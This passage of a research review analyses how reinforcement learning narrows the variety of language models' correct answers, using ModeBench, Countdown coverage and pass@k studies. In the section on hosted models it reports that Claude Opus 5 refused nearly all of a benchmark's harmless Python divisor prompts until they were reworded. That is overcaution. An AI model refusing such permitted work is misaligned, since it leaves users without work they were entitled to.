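In *Beyond Inference-Time Search*, Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues (2026) report a real case of narrow answers with high quality. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-14B to write programs that solve a difficult selection problem, in which an item's value depends on which others are chosen. In three training runs, 97.8% of the programs found a valid selection, and the average value was only 5.0% below the best that any tested method had found. Yet 99.8% of the successful programs followed one template.

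The template was simulated annealing, a search that makes small random changes and sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a dead end. The 99.8% figure comes from one program per problem, so it shows that the model used the same strategy across problems but doesn't measure how much repeated answers to one problem would vary.

The untrained model wrote varied but unsuccessful programs. Of its 192,000 programs, 191,699 had different text. When Massoudi and colleagues kept the best of 64 programs for each problem, the solutions fell 28.7% short of the best known value. They also searched the whole collection for a single program that worked well on every problem, and the best one had a gap of 24.0%. About 22% of the programs resembled simulated annealing, but more than a quarter of those compared each new solution with the best one so far instead of the current one, which stops the search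 from escaping local optima. The programs used far fewer than 191,699 different strategies, but they did use several, and this variety did not make up for the mistakes.

Penalizing low diversity during training made the results worse. Only 61.3% of solutions were valid, and the average gap was 44.6%. Massoudi and colleagues attribute this to how few templates satisfy the constraints. On such a problem, most alternatives to the dominant answer fail.

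### Drawing more samples

Li and colleagues also tested for repetition indirectly, by drawing up to 16 answers per problem on MM-NP-Bench. They expected a collapsed policy's QR to level off quickly as $k$ grows, because further samples would repeat the same solution. GRPO's SR rose from 54.7% with one answer to 96.0% with sixteen, while its QR rose more gradually and levelled off at 51.9%. DMPO's SR rose from 57.7% to 97.9% and its QR from 25.9% to 58.3%. Li and colleagues take the difference as strong evidence that DMPO keeps a broader set of good solutions.

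The scores for a single answer don't match those in the main results, though they should. DMPO's QR is 25.9% in this test and 43.1% in the main table, a difference far too large to be chance with 1,000 instances. Li and colleagues don't explain it. The cause might be a different temperature, checkpoint or selection of tasks.

The mismatch matters because the argument depends on how much each model gains from extra samples. DMPO gains 32.4 points if it starts from 25.9%, but only 15.2 if it starts from the main table's figure, which is close to GRPO's gain of 13.5 from the same table. This comparison is rough because it combines figures from two evaluations, but it shows how much the claimed contrast depends on one unexplained number.

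The scores at sixteen samples are more informative. Both models solved nearly every problem, but DMPO's QR was 6.4 points higher. DMPO therefore found better answers with a modest number of samples. This is useful, but it doesn't show that DMPO could produce more distinct solutions.

Best-of-k quality depends on how widely the answers vary in quality. If the valid answers to a problem have ratios that follow a bell curve, the best of 16 is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. With a hundred different tours whose ratios have a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of 16 would therefore beat the mean by less than 0.04. If a model produced only two tours, equally likely, with ratios of 0.6 and 1.0, the average would be 0.8 and the best of 16 would be nearly 1.0. Best-of-k quality also levelled off for the untrained model's programs in Massoudi and colleagues' study as the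 number of samples grew, although nearly all the programs were different texts.

GRPO's SR rises with more samples, which would not happen if the model gave one fixed answer to each problem. It solved 96.0% of the problems at least once in sixteen attempts but only 54.7% at the first attempt, so it must have given both valid and invalid answers on at least 41% of them. Its valid answers to each problem could still all have been the same, which is the case Li and colleagues have in mind. Comparing those answers with each other would have shown whether they were.

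### Reward, length and entropy during training

In the training curves on MM-NP-Bench, GRPO's reward levels off at roughly 0.75 after about 100 steps, while DMPO's continues to about 0.85. Li and colleagues call this plateau the signature of mode collapse. Collapse would cause a plateau, since groups of identical answers give no learning signal. But a model that has reached the limit of its skill also stops improving, however varied its answers are.

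These rewards are much higher than the test scores. Subtracting the 0.1 for formatting from GRPO's 0.75 leaves a QR of 0.65, compared with 0.384 on the benchmark. The training set may have been easier because it left out problems that the starting model solved less than 5% of the time. The curves show progress on the training problems and don't carry over directly to the test.

GRPO's answers also shrank from about 600 tokens to fewer than 200, while DMPO's stayed near 400. Li and colleagues describe the short answers as shortcuts that skip thorough reasoning. That is plausible, and it offers another explanation for lower quality. A model that no longer compares alternatives before answering may give worse solutions even if it gives a different one each time.

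DMPO had lower token entropy than GRPO, which fits poorly with the view that GRPO is the collapsed policy. Li and colleagues interpret GRPO's higher entropy as random confusion and DMPO's lower entropy as confident reasoning along several different lines. Answer length could explain part of the difference. In a short answer, a larger share of the tokens belongs to the solution itself, such as the order of the cities, where the model may be less certain than in the surrounding prose. Token entropy depends on too many things to show whether GRPO collapsed, and only a comparison of the solutions could show that DMPO's reasoning followed different lines.

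### How to check a training run

Each explanation of high SR with low QR predicts something different about measurements that the two scores leave out:

| Finding | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Fewer distinct solutions than before among equally many valid answers, and lower best-of-k quality | Collapse onto mediocre solutions |
| Fewer distinct solutions, but equal or higher best-of-k quality | Collapse onto good solutions |
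| Many distinct solutions, with low best-of-k quality both before and after training | Lack of skill |
| Lower conditional quality overall, but not on problems that the model already solved before training | Newly solved problems that are harder |
| Low QR, although the answers are as good as those of a reasonable simple method | A very strong reference solver |

More than one of these can be true of the same run. A researcher can separate them as follows:

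1. Set aside test problems before training. Sample the starting model and the trained model with the same prompts, temperature, length limit and number of answers, for example 64 per problem.
2. Save every complete solution along with its validity and ratio. Convert equivalent solutions to one form, so that a tour always starts at the lowest-numbered city and goes first to the lower-numbered of its two neighbours in the tour.
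3. Report SR on all problems. Compare conditional quality on the problems that both models solved, separately for each task.
4. Compute best-of-k quality for several values of $k$, and check that the value at $k = 1$ agrees with the reported QR.
5. Count the distinct solutions among equal numbers of valid answers from each model, or compute the pairwise diversity (PCMD). For long tours, also measure what share of their links two answers have in common. Two tours of 50 cities can share 48 links and still count as distinct.
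6. Score random valid answers and a simple greedy method on the same problems, and use an exact solver where the problems are small enough.
7. Repeat the training with several random seeds. d'Aliberti and colleagues used five for each setting of their main experiment.

The last step can change the conclusion. The share of valid solutions from Massoudi and colleagues' main method varied by only 0.2 percentage points across three seeds. When they changed only how the reward was scaled, the average fell to 70.4%, with a standard deviation of 24.4 points. A single run of that version could have looked nearly as good as the original or far worse.

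## How much do models narrow on problems whose solutions can be identified?

Because ModeBench's checker labels each correct answer with its solution mode, d'Aliberti and colleagues could count solutions directly instead of inferring narrowing from quality. The benchmark has five tasks:

| Task | What the model writes | Two answers are the same mode if they have | Listed modes per problem at Level 1: mean (range) |
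|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | colours for the uncoloured points | the same colours | 6.3 (4–12) |
| Countdown | an expression that makes a target from given numbers | the same calculation, apart from the order within a sum or product | 4.5 (2–8) |
| Python factors | a one-line function that returns a divisor of each given number | the same returned divisors | 229 (16–1,512) |
| MathIR | a sequence of operations that solves a linear equation | the same sequence of equations | 5 |
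| PantryPlan | a choice of ingredients for a snack that meets nutritional limits | the same ingredients | 18.2 (8–40) |

In Countdown and MathIR, the modes are different ways to reach the same result. For example, to solve x/2 − 9 = −1, a model can add 9 and then double both sides, or double first. In the other tasks, the modes are different results.

One Python problem asks for one divisor of each of 18, 82, 91 and 93, excluding 1 and the number itself. There are four choices for 18 and two for each of the others, so the problem has 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 modes. The obvious approach is to return the smallest divisor every time, and many of the other combinations would require contrived code. Counting modes therefore overstates the practical loss when a model produces only one of the 32.

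Each task has five difficulty levels, with 384 training problems and 128 test problems per level. Graphs have three uncoloured points at Level 1 and four at Level 2. Level 3 is meant to be about as hard for the untrained Qwen2.5-3B as Level 1 is for the untrained Qwen2.5-0.5B.

### Before and after training

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, Falcon3-1B and Qwen2.5-3B on Level 1 with Dr. GRPO, GRPO and MaxRL, using five random seeds. Each update used 16 answers to one problem. The prompts included an instruction to give a final answer without explanation, and most answers had a limit of 192 tokens or fewer.

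For Qwen2.5-3B, PCMD (the probability that two correct answers belong to different modes) fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of algorithm and task. The loss was clearest on the Python task, where the model solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way before training, but as few as 22 after training with Dr. GRPO.

The smallest model narrowed most. PCMD fell by about 99% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and by 51% to 65% for the two larger models, averaged over the tasks where it could be measured. On PantryPlan, the 0.5B model started with a PCMD of 0.91, equivalent to about 11 equally common modes, and ended with almost exactly one mode after Dr. GRPO. On the Python task, eight answers from the untrained 0.5B model nearly always had different texts, but by the end of each of the five Dr. GRPO runs, all eight had the same text.

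Among eight answers, the number of modes beyond the first also fell, by 98% to 99% for the smallest model and by 42% to 72% for the others. Dr. GRPO nevertheless increased the share of correct answers for every model on every task.

Poorly chosen training settings could have exaggerated the narrowing, so d'Aliberti and colleagues also tuned the learning rate, batch size and entropy bonus separately for each task to improve accuracy. The tuned 0.5B models still had a PCMD below 0.1 on graph colouring and PantryPlan.

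### Variety that came from guessing

A PantryPlan answer is a string of six binary digits, so only 64 answers are possible, and about 18 of them are valid on an average problem. A program that picked digits at random would be right about 28% of the time and have a PCMD near 0.94. The untrained 0.5B model's PCMD of 0.91 is close to this, so much of its variety may have come from guessing. If so, training replaced lucky guesses with one reliable answer, which is a smaller loss than if the model had stopped producing ten solutions it could find without guessing.

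Guessing still works well when several attempts are allowed. At Level 1, there are 27 ways to colour the three missing points of a graph, and if six are valid, eight random guesses include a valid one about 87% of the time. In two Dr. GRPO runs that served as a baseline for the tuning, the trained 0.5B model found a valid colouring within eight attempts on only about a third of the test problems. It had become so repetitive that it did worse than random guessing would.

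These results show that training can remove nearly all variety from a small model's correct answers. They are a poor guide to how much variety a stronger model would lose, because it may start with several solutions it can find reliably.

### Seven hosted models

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven much stronger models through their providers' online services. Each model gave eight answers to each of 1,920 problems from Levels 1 to 3. The last column below leaves out the Python task and corrects for differences in formatting:

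| Model | Average PCMD | Effective number of modes | Different solutions in eight answers, Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.320 | 1.47 | 1.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.302 | 1.43 | 1.79 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.264 | 1.36 | 1.62 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.239 | 1.31 | 1.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.226 | 1.29 | 1.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.215 | 1.27 | 1.56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.142 | 1.17 | 1.35 |

On those Level 3 problems, every model found a correct answer within eight attempts at least 99.4% of the time, but usually found only one or two different solutions. The most striking case is GPT-5.6 Sol on graph colouring, where all 1,024 of its Level 3 answers were valid but 95.1% of the pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. If it had chosen evenly among the valid colourings, about 19% of pairs would have matched.

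The averages are a poor basis for ranking the models. They cover 13 of the 15 combinations of task and level, presumably because Claude Opus 5 refused nearly all the Python prompts at Levels 2 and 3. DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall average is higher than its average at any single level, so the overall and per-level averages must cover different sets of results. Providers' interfaces and default settings also differ.

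Small models can have a higher PCMD. The most varied model with fewer than two billion parameters had a PCMD of 0.57 but solved only 27% of its problems. Some of that variety may again reflect guessing, so a lower PCMD in a stronger model doesn't by itself mean that the model has lost anything.

The tests covered only the finished models, so they show that the answers are concentrated but can't show that reinforcement learning caused it. Yu and colleagues define mode collapse by comparison with the initial policy, which these tests didn't include. The models could have acquired their preferences from their original training text or from imitating example answers. A systematic method would also concentrate the answers. For example, someone who always gives the next uncoloured point the lowest permitted number will produce the same colouring every time, even if they know others. The prompts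 also requested only one answer, and nothing in them encouraged variety. Developers have since released newer models, whose results could differ.

### Drawing 512 answers

Eight answers could miss solutions that a model gives only occasionally. d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore drew 512 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol for each of 480 problems, a total of 245,760. The table gives the average number of different correct solutions for four of the tasks:

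| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Listed solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 2.53 | 2.63 | 1.72 | about 6 at Level 1 |
| MathIR | 1.91 | 1.00 | 0.97 | at least 5 |
| Python factors | 3.75 | 1.44 | 1.34 | about 222, 336 and 355 |
| PantryPlan | 4.9 to 6.9 across the levels | | | 16 to 17 |

A solution that doesn't appear in 512 independent answers has a probability below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. The missing solutions are therefore too rare for ordinary repeated sampling to find, except on PantryPlan, where going from 256 to 512 answers still added 0.6 to 0.7 solutions per problem. On MathIR at Levels 2 and 3, the second 256 answers added almost none.

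### Wording, temperature and reasoning

The MathIR result depends heavily on the prompt. The standard prompts at Levels 2 and 3 contained guidance about the order of operations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, removing this guidance increased the number of different solutions in eight correct answers by about 0.87 at both levels. That increase nearly doubles the number, since 512 answers to the standard prompts had produced only about one solution per problem. For GPT-5.4, the increase was 0.79 at Level 2 and 0.20 at Level 3. Part of the hosted models' concentration on this task therefore came from following the guidance. The small models that d'Aliberti and colleagues trained still used one solution per problem without it.

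Changing the Python prompt affected Claude Opus 5 even more. When the prompt asked directly for an expression and had no system message, the model almost stopped refusing and its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. It then gave about 1.4 different solutions in eight answers, so its solutions were concentrated on this task as well.

Raising the temperature increased the variety of solutions in some cases. With reasoning switched off, going from temperature 0 to 2 raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average number of different solutions in eight answers from 0.67 to 1.15. Part of this gain came from solving more problems at least once, but the average number of solutions beyond the first also rose, from 0.02 to 0.35. Accuracy per answer fell from 62% to 56%. When Kimi K3's temperature was raised from 1.0 to 1.5, 696 of its 960 answers reached the length limit and accuracy fell from 97% to 21%. Temperature had little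 effect on the 0.5B models trained with Dr. GRPO. Their PCMD stayed at or below 0.021 at every temperature up to 2 on the four tasks where it could be measured.

Switching off reasoning raised PCMD from 0.15 to 0.36 for Grok 4.3, from 0.29 to 0.43 for Kimi K3 and from 0.28 to 0.37 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It hardly changed PCMD for Claude Opus 4.8 and lowered it for the two OpenAI models. Reasoning before answering therefore seems to lead some models to the same solution more often, as a systematic search would. All five models in the main comparison solved fewer problems without reasoning.

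Merging modes can only lower PCMD, so a broader definition of a mode can't make the models look more varied. The answers looked more concentrated under d'Aliberti and colleagues' broader definitions, which also treat a divisor and its partner (such as 2 and 9 for 18) as one choice. These definitions could still change how much PCMD falls during training, because they also lower its starting value.

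Different models often prefer different solutions. For all 21 pairs of hosted models, four answers from each model included more distinct solutions than eight answers from just one of them, averaged over the two. The gain ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 solutions per problem. Mixing models wouldn't help if each problem had one obvious solution.

### Coverage on Countdown

On Countdown, it's also possible to list every solution and measure the share a model finds, which Zhou and Li (2026) call coverage in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*. Their solver lists every expression that reaches the target from three or four numbers, and treats expressions as the same if they differ only in the order or grouping of additions or multiplications. They then draw 320 answers per problem and count how many of the listed solutions appear.

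They followed two training runs. For the first, they trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older algorithm that estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of comparing answers within a group. For the second, they used published checkpoints of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained with GRPO. They tested the PPO run on 150 problems and the GRPO run on 135, none of which were used in training.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy | pass@64 | Coverage |
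|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, before training | 0.1% | 7.6% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 50.0% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 150 | 32.3% | 44.1% | 15.2% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 37.6% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 63.3% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 57.0% | 26.8% |

Coverage fell by 67% between steps 50 and 275 of the PPO run, and by 43% in the GRPO run. In the PPO run, the average number of correct answers per problem rose from about 16 to about 91 over the same period, so the model gave many more correct answers but found fewer solutions. (The text of the paper describes the gain in accuracy as more than fiftyfold, but from 5.1% to 28.5% it is less than sixfold.)

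The 67% fall is measured from step 50, in the middle of training, which Zhou and Li chose because it was the first checkpoint that reliably wrote answers in the required format. The original model rarely did, so it covered only 9.7% of the solutions, slightly less than the final model. The model therefore first found more solutions during training, then lost most of them.

The drop in coverage also combines two different losses. The model solved 91 of the 150 problems at step 50, but by step 275 it no longer solved 33 of those 91, which account for slightly more than half of the drop. None of its later answers to these 33 problems had a readable format. The test allowed only 256 tokens, compared with 1,024 in training, so the limit may have cut off some attempts.

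The rest of the drop is narrowing in the strict sense. On the 58 problems that the model solved at both steps, accuracy rose from 12% to 74% while coverage fell from 56% to 29%. The best of 20 combinations of decoding settings, at temperature 2, brought overall coverage at step 275 to only 19.4%, well below the 33.7% at step 50.

### Which part of the answer changes

Zhou and Li group the solutions by their first number and operation, which they call the entrance. For example, 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5 both make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, and they share the entrance "4 ×". A model can lose a solution because it no longer starts with the solution's entrance or because it can no longer finish the calculation.

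To separate these possibilities, they took 1,530 correct solutions from the solver and measured how likely the PPO model was to produce each token at steps 25 and 275. For tokens before the first operation, the average log-probability fell by 4.50 between the two steps, which makes a typical token about 90 times less likely. For tokens after it, the average fell by only 0.28. In the GRPO run, the corresponding falls were 8.08 and 0.71.

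The ratio of 16 to 1 in the PPO run overstates the contrast somewhat, because the opening contains few tokens. The opening accounts for nearly three quarters of the total fall when summed over all tokens. Some of this may also come from wording, since training makes a model less likely to introduce a calculation in any style other than its own.

In a more direct test, Zhou and Li gave the model the entrance to a solution, a short beginning such as "Let me try: 4 *", and checked whether it completed a valid solution from there. They chose up to two entrances per problem from the solver's list, regardless of which ones the model preferred. At step 275 of the PPO run, the model completed a solution with the chosen entrance in 1.8% of attempts without the prefix and 21.2% with it. Only about 7% of possible continuations reach the target, so the model was doing more than guessing. In a similar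 test, giving the model only the first number didn't help.

At step 50 the same prefix raised completion by about the same proportion, from 0.9% to 11.3%, so the twelvefold increase alone doesn't show that training closed these entrances. Any model will use an entrance more often if the prompt forces it to. The comparison between checkpoints is more informative, because the later model finished the calculation more often than the earlier one when given the entrance, although it chose among entrances less evenly without the prefix.

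The best evidence comes from 28 entrances that the model used at step 50 but never in 320 answers at step 275. When Zhou and Li supplied these entrances, the step-275 model completed 53% of its attempts, compared with 48% for the step-50 model. The difference is within the margin of error, but the later model could clearly still finish from them. That isn't true of all unused entrances, since the completion rate was only 8.7% in a broader set of 276 that the model never used, taken from a separate collection of problems.

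In the GRPO run the effect was smaller, an increase from 10.4% to 18.8%. The prefix also lowered the chance of reaching any valid solution from 43% to 35%. The model's preferred way of starting a solution was more reliable than the alternatives, so its narrowing somewhat helped a user who wanted a single correct answer.

### Supervised fine-tuning as a comparison

A model can learn to solve Countdown without narrowing this much. Zhou and Li trained other copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model the GRPO run started from, to imitate solutions written by the solver. One copy, trained on up to four solutions per problem, reached 70.9% coverage and 33.3% accuracy, compared with 26.8% coverage and 42.9% accuracy for the final GRPO model.

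The GRPO model was more accurate, but the difference in accuracy probably doesn't explain the gap. At step 100, when its accuracy was about 32%, its coverage was 38.5%. That figure comes from other problems, with only 64 answers per problem, so this is a rough check.

The training data also differed. The solver supplied several solutions per problem, selected to have different entrances, whereas the GRPO model had to find its own. When trained on one solution per problem, imitation reached 47.1% coverage but only 12.0% accuracy. The experiment shows that a 3B model can still produce many different solutions while succeeding on a third of its attempts, but it doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of better examples.

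### Small models and short answers

Although the two studies used different measures and algorithms, both found that correct answers became less varied as accuracy rose. In both, sampling the trained models at higher temperatures did not restore most of the lost variety. The narrowing ranged from nearly complete for the 0.5B model on ModeBench to a halving of coverage on the Countdown problems that Zhou and Li's PPO model still solved.

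All of these before-and-after measurements come from models with about three billion parameters or fewer, most of them from the Qwen2.5 family. d'Aliberti and colleagues also trained a 7B model with MaxRL, with only one run per task. The runs ended with a PCMD of 0.001 on Countdown and 0.38 on PantryPlan. On MathIR the model stopped giving correct answers, with none in 4,096 attempts, so that run provides no measure of variety.

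The answers are also short. A ModeBench answer contains no reasoning, and in Zhou and Li's Countdown problems only six to ten tokens of calculation follow the entrance. A longer solution gives a model more points at which to branch off and more chances to make a mistake after an unfamiliar start. When Zhou and Li supplied partial calculations of different lengths on four-number problems, the later PPO model's advantage over the earlier one shrank as more of the calculation was left to complete. A model that writes thousands of tokens before answering might consider several solutions and report only one, in which case counting final answers would understate how widely it searches.

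## Do reasoning models explore less after reinforcement learning?

Few studies have counted solution modes on problems that take pages of reasoning. Researchers more often sample hundreds or thousands of answers to each problem and compare pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is correct, before and after training. Their results have led to a dispute about whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

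### The pass@k crossover

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B on six benchmarks, from school problems to the American competition AIME. They also tested coding and problems that include pictures. The trained models scored higher at $k = 1$, but the original models overtook them as $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the original 32B model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$.

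Their own GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B shows how the gap develops. They trained on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and tested on 821 others, as well as on the easier MATH-500:

| | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| Step 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| Step 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
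| Step 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Between the start of training and step 450, pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test fell by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. Most of that loss came after step 150, when accuracy was rising only slowly. Yue and colleagues also compared six algorithms, using the step-150 model for GRPO. At 256 samples, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the untrained one on MATH-500, and three scored higher on the Omni-MATH test, so their claim that untrained models consistently do better at large $k$ is too strong.

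On any single problem, the model with the higher success rate also has the higher pass@k at every $k$, so the models' average pass@k curves can cross only if the trained model has become worse on some problems. For example, a model that solves each of 100 problems 10% of the time has a pass@256 of nearly 100%. If training raises the success rate to 50% on 80 of them and lowers it to 0.01% on the other 20, pass@1 rises from 10% to 40% while pass@256 falls to about 80%.

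A crossover is therefore evidence that the model can no longer solve some problems in a practical number of attempts. It is not evidence that the model has lost alternative solutions to the problems it still solves.

The lists of solved problems fit this description. On AIME 2024, the 7B model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once before reinforcement learning. Afterward, it solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Among about 50 coding problems, a trained model failed to solve four that it had solved before training, and solved one that it hadn't.

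The drop in sampling randomness explains only part of the loss. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its token entropy matched that of the untrained model. This improved the trained model's pass@k slightly, but the untrained model still scored higher at large $k$.

They also conclude that all of a trained model's reasoning already exists in the starting model. They tested this with perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. The trained model's answers had low perplexity under the starting model, so they resembled answers the starting model already tended to produce. But the test covered only two problems. The claim is also hard to test without stating how often an answer must appear to count as existing, because a language model gives every text some probability.

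### Problems gained and lost

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, matched the results problem by problem. They gave each pair of models the same number of attempts, from 256 to 16,384 depending on the test, and counted a problem as solved if at least one answer passed the checker:

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
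| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 |
| Kangheng-OVR-7B (problems with pictures) | 781 | 3 | 4 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. When successes are rare, some problems change category by chance, but chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses. Chance could plausibly explain the differences for Phi-4, OLMo and Kangheng-OVR, but not the much larger ones for ProRL and Skywork-OR1.

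The ProRL results matter most to the dispute because Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) designed the method to keep a model exploring during prolonged training, and argued that it expands what the model can solve. ProRL uses a KL penalty and periodically resets the reference policy. Four of its developers also worked on *The Invisible Leash?*. The second version of the ProRL model solved 5.7% of the problems that its starting model had missed, but failed on 6.8% of those the starting model had solved. The starting model had already learned from the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, so this comparison measures only what the later reinforcement learning changed.

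The effect varied by task. On difficult graph-colouring problems, ProRL raised first-attempt success from 12% to 96%, though both ProRL and the starting model solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL raised first-attempt success from 4% to 28%, but after 1,024 attempts the starting model had solved 40% of the problems and ProRL 30%. On three other tasks, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested.

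Wu and colleagues also tracked a 1.5B model during training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 by step 30. By step 300, it had gained 5 and lost 61.

Supervised fine-tuning did not cause the same losses. Wu and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO and another with supervised fine-tuning, using the same problem set. On Minerva, the DAPO model solved 40.8% of the problems with one attempt, compared with 36.0% for the supervised model. With 256 attempts, the supervised model solved 66.9%, the untrained model 63.2% and the DAPO model 55.2%. As in the Countdown comparison, the supervised model had the advantage of examples to imitate.

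### How learning one problem can harm another

The verifier never rewards failure on a problem, so the losses need an explanation. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, attribute them to interference between problems, which is possible because all problems share the model's parameters. For a small learning rate $\eta$, an update on answer $y$ to problem $x$ changes the log-probability of answer $y'$ to problem $x'$ by approximately

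$$\eta\,A(x,y)\;\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y'\mid x')$$

where $A$ is the advantage. The dot product is positive if the same change in the parameters would make both answers more likely. Reinforcing a correct answer can therefore make a correct answer to another problem less likely if their dot product is negative. Penalising a wrong answer can do the same if the dot product is positive, for example because the wrong answer begins with steps that are right for the other problem.

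Nguyen and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy rose, but pass@256 across four benchmarks dropped below the starting model's after about 300 steps. Using answers saved from the starting model, they found that the updates increasingly lowered the probability of its correct solutions as training continued. When they compared pairs of checkpoints, pass@128 fell more where this effect was stronger.

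This correlation supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The probability of an old solution can fall because the model words its answers differently, even if it still uses the same method. Longer training could also cause both more interference and lower pass@k.

On-policy sampling makes the damage harder to repair, because once interference has made success on a problem rare, training seldom samples a correct answer to reinforce. Nguyen and colleagues call this "winner-take-all" because the problems that were easiest at the start receive most of the useful signal.

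### The overtraining account

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, ask which updates could raise pass@k at all. For a problem with success probability $p$, the effect of a small increase in $p$ is

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

For $k = 256$, this is 256 when $p$ is zero but only about $4 \times 10^{-13}$ when $p$ is 1/8. A model that solves a problem in one of eight attempts on average will almost certainly solve it within 256, so more training on that problem can raise accuracy but can barely raise pass@256. Chen and colleagues call such training "overtraining" with respect to pass@256.

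Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on about 7,500 problems for 20 passes through the data. The share of problems with at least seven correct answers out of a group of eight rose from 16% to 64%. Between passes 5 and 20, average accuracy on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Saturation explains why most updates can't raise pass@256, but not why they lower it. Reinforcing one solution to a problem that the model already solves doesn't reduce success on that problem. The updates must reduce success on other problems through the shared parameters, so overtraining can't explain the losses without something like interference.

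Chen and colleagues also tracked 976 problems from three benchmarks that they had not used for training. The starting model solved 711 of them at least once in 256 attempts. After 20 passes, it had gained 38 problems and lost 152. The table shows how many correct answers the model gave to these problems in whichever of the two tests it solved them:

| Correct answers in 256 attempts | Problems gained | Problems lost |
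|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 38 | 152 |
| At least 2 | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 32 |

The number of correct answers matters because a single success can be luck. A problem with a constant success rate of 0.5% has a 28% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, and it would then probably appear newly solved in the next 256. If the success rate hasn't changed and the two tests together contain five correct answers, there is about a 3% chance that all five are in the later test.

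Only three of the gains had at least five correct answers, compared with 32 of the losses. The model gained more problems early on, 70 after two passes, but again only three met that threshold. Chen and colleagues are right that a fall in average pass@256 can hide new successes, but their evidence for lost problems is much stronger than their evidence for new ability.

In a more direct experiment, they updated the model only on problems for which all eight answers were wrong. This raised pass@256 above the starting model's on two difficult benchmarks. Training only on problems with one, four or eight correct answers tended to lower pass@256, with generally larger drops for the easier problems.

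A model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from a group of eight wrong answers, so this experiment used an algorithm that gives each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average. The model trained on unsolved problems was therefore only penalised for wrong answers, while the model trained on fully solved problems was only rewarded for correct ones. Their training differed in both problem difficulty and the kind of update, so the benefit might come from penalising wrong answers rather than from concentrating on hard problems. Chen and colleagues ran each method once, on models of about 7B parameters.

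### Lucky guesses and the case for new abilities

A checker that tests only the final answer accepts a correct number reached by faulty reasoning. Correct answers of this kind matter more as $k$ grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. With 1,024 random guesses, the chance of at least one correct answer is about 64%.

Guessing can favour the untrained model even if both models reason equally badly. A model whose wrong answers vary may reach the correct number by chance over many attempts, while a model that repeats one wrong number gains nothing from trying again. Reinforcement learning could therefore lower pass@k just by making wrong answers less varied. In every comparison between a trained model and its starting model, Wu and colleagues found that the trained model's final answers, including wrong ones, were more concentrated.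 Part of that change reflects higher accuracy, since correct answers to the same problem agree.

A scheduling task in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (Alam and Rastogi, 2025) shows how large the effect of guessing can be. The model receives a list of activities with start and end times and has to choose as many as possible without overlaps. Each problem has one best schedule, and the answer is the number of activities in it, which is at most 16. Alam and Rastogi trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and rewarded only the correct number.

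With 256 attempts, the untrained model gave the right number for nearly every problem, slightly more often than the trained model did. But it gave the right schedule for only 14% of them, compared with 64% for the trained model. Counting only final answers therefore made the untrained model look slightly better at large $k$, although it was much worse at the task.

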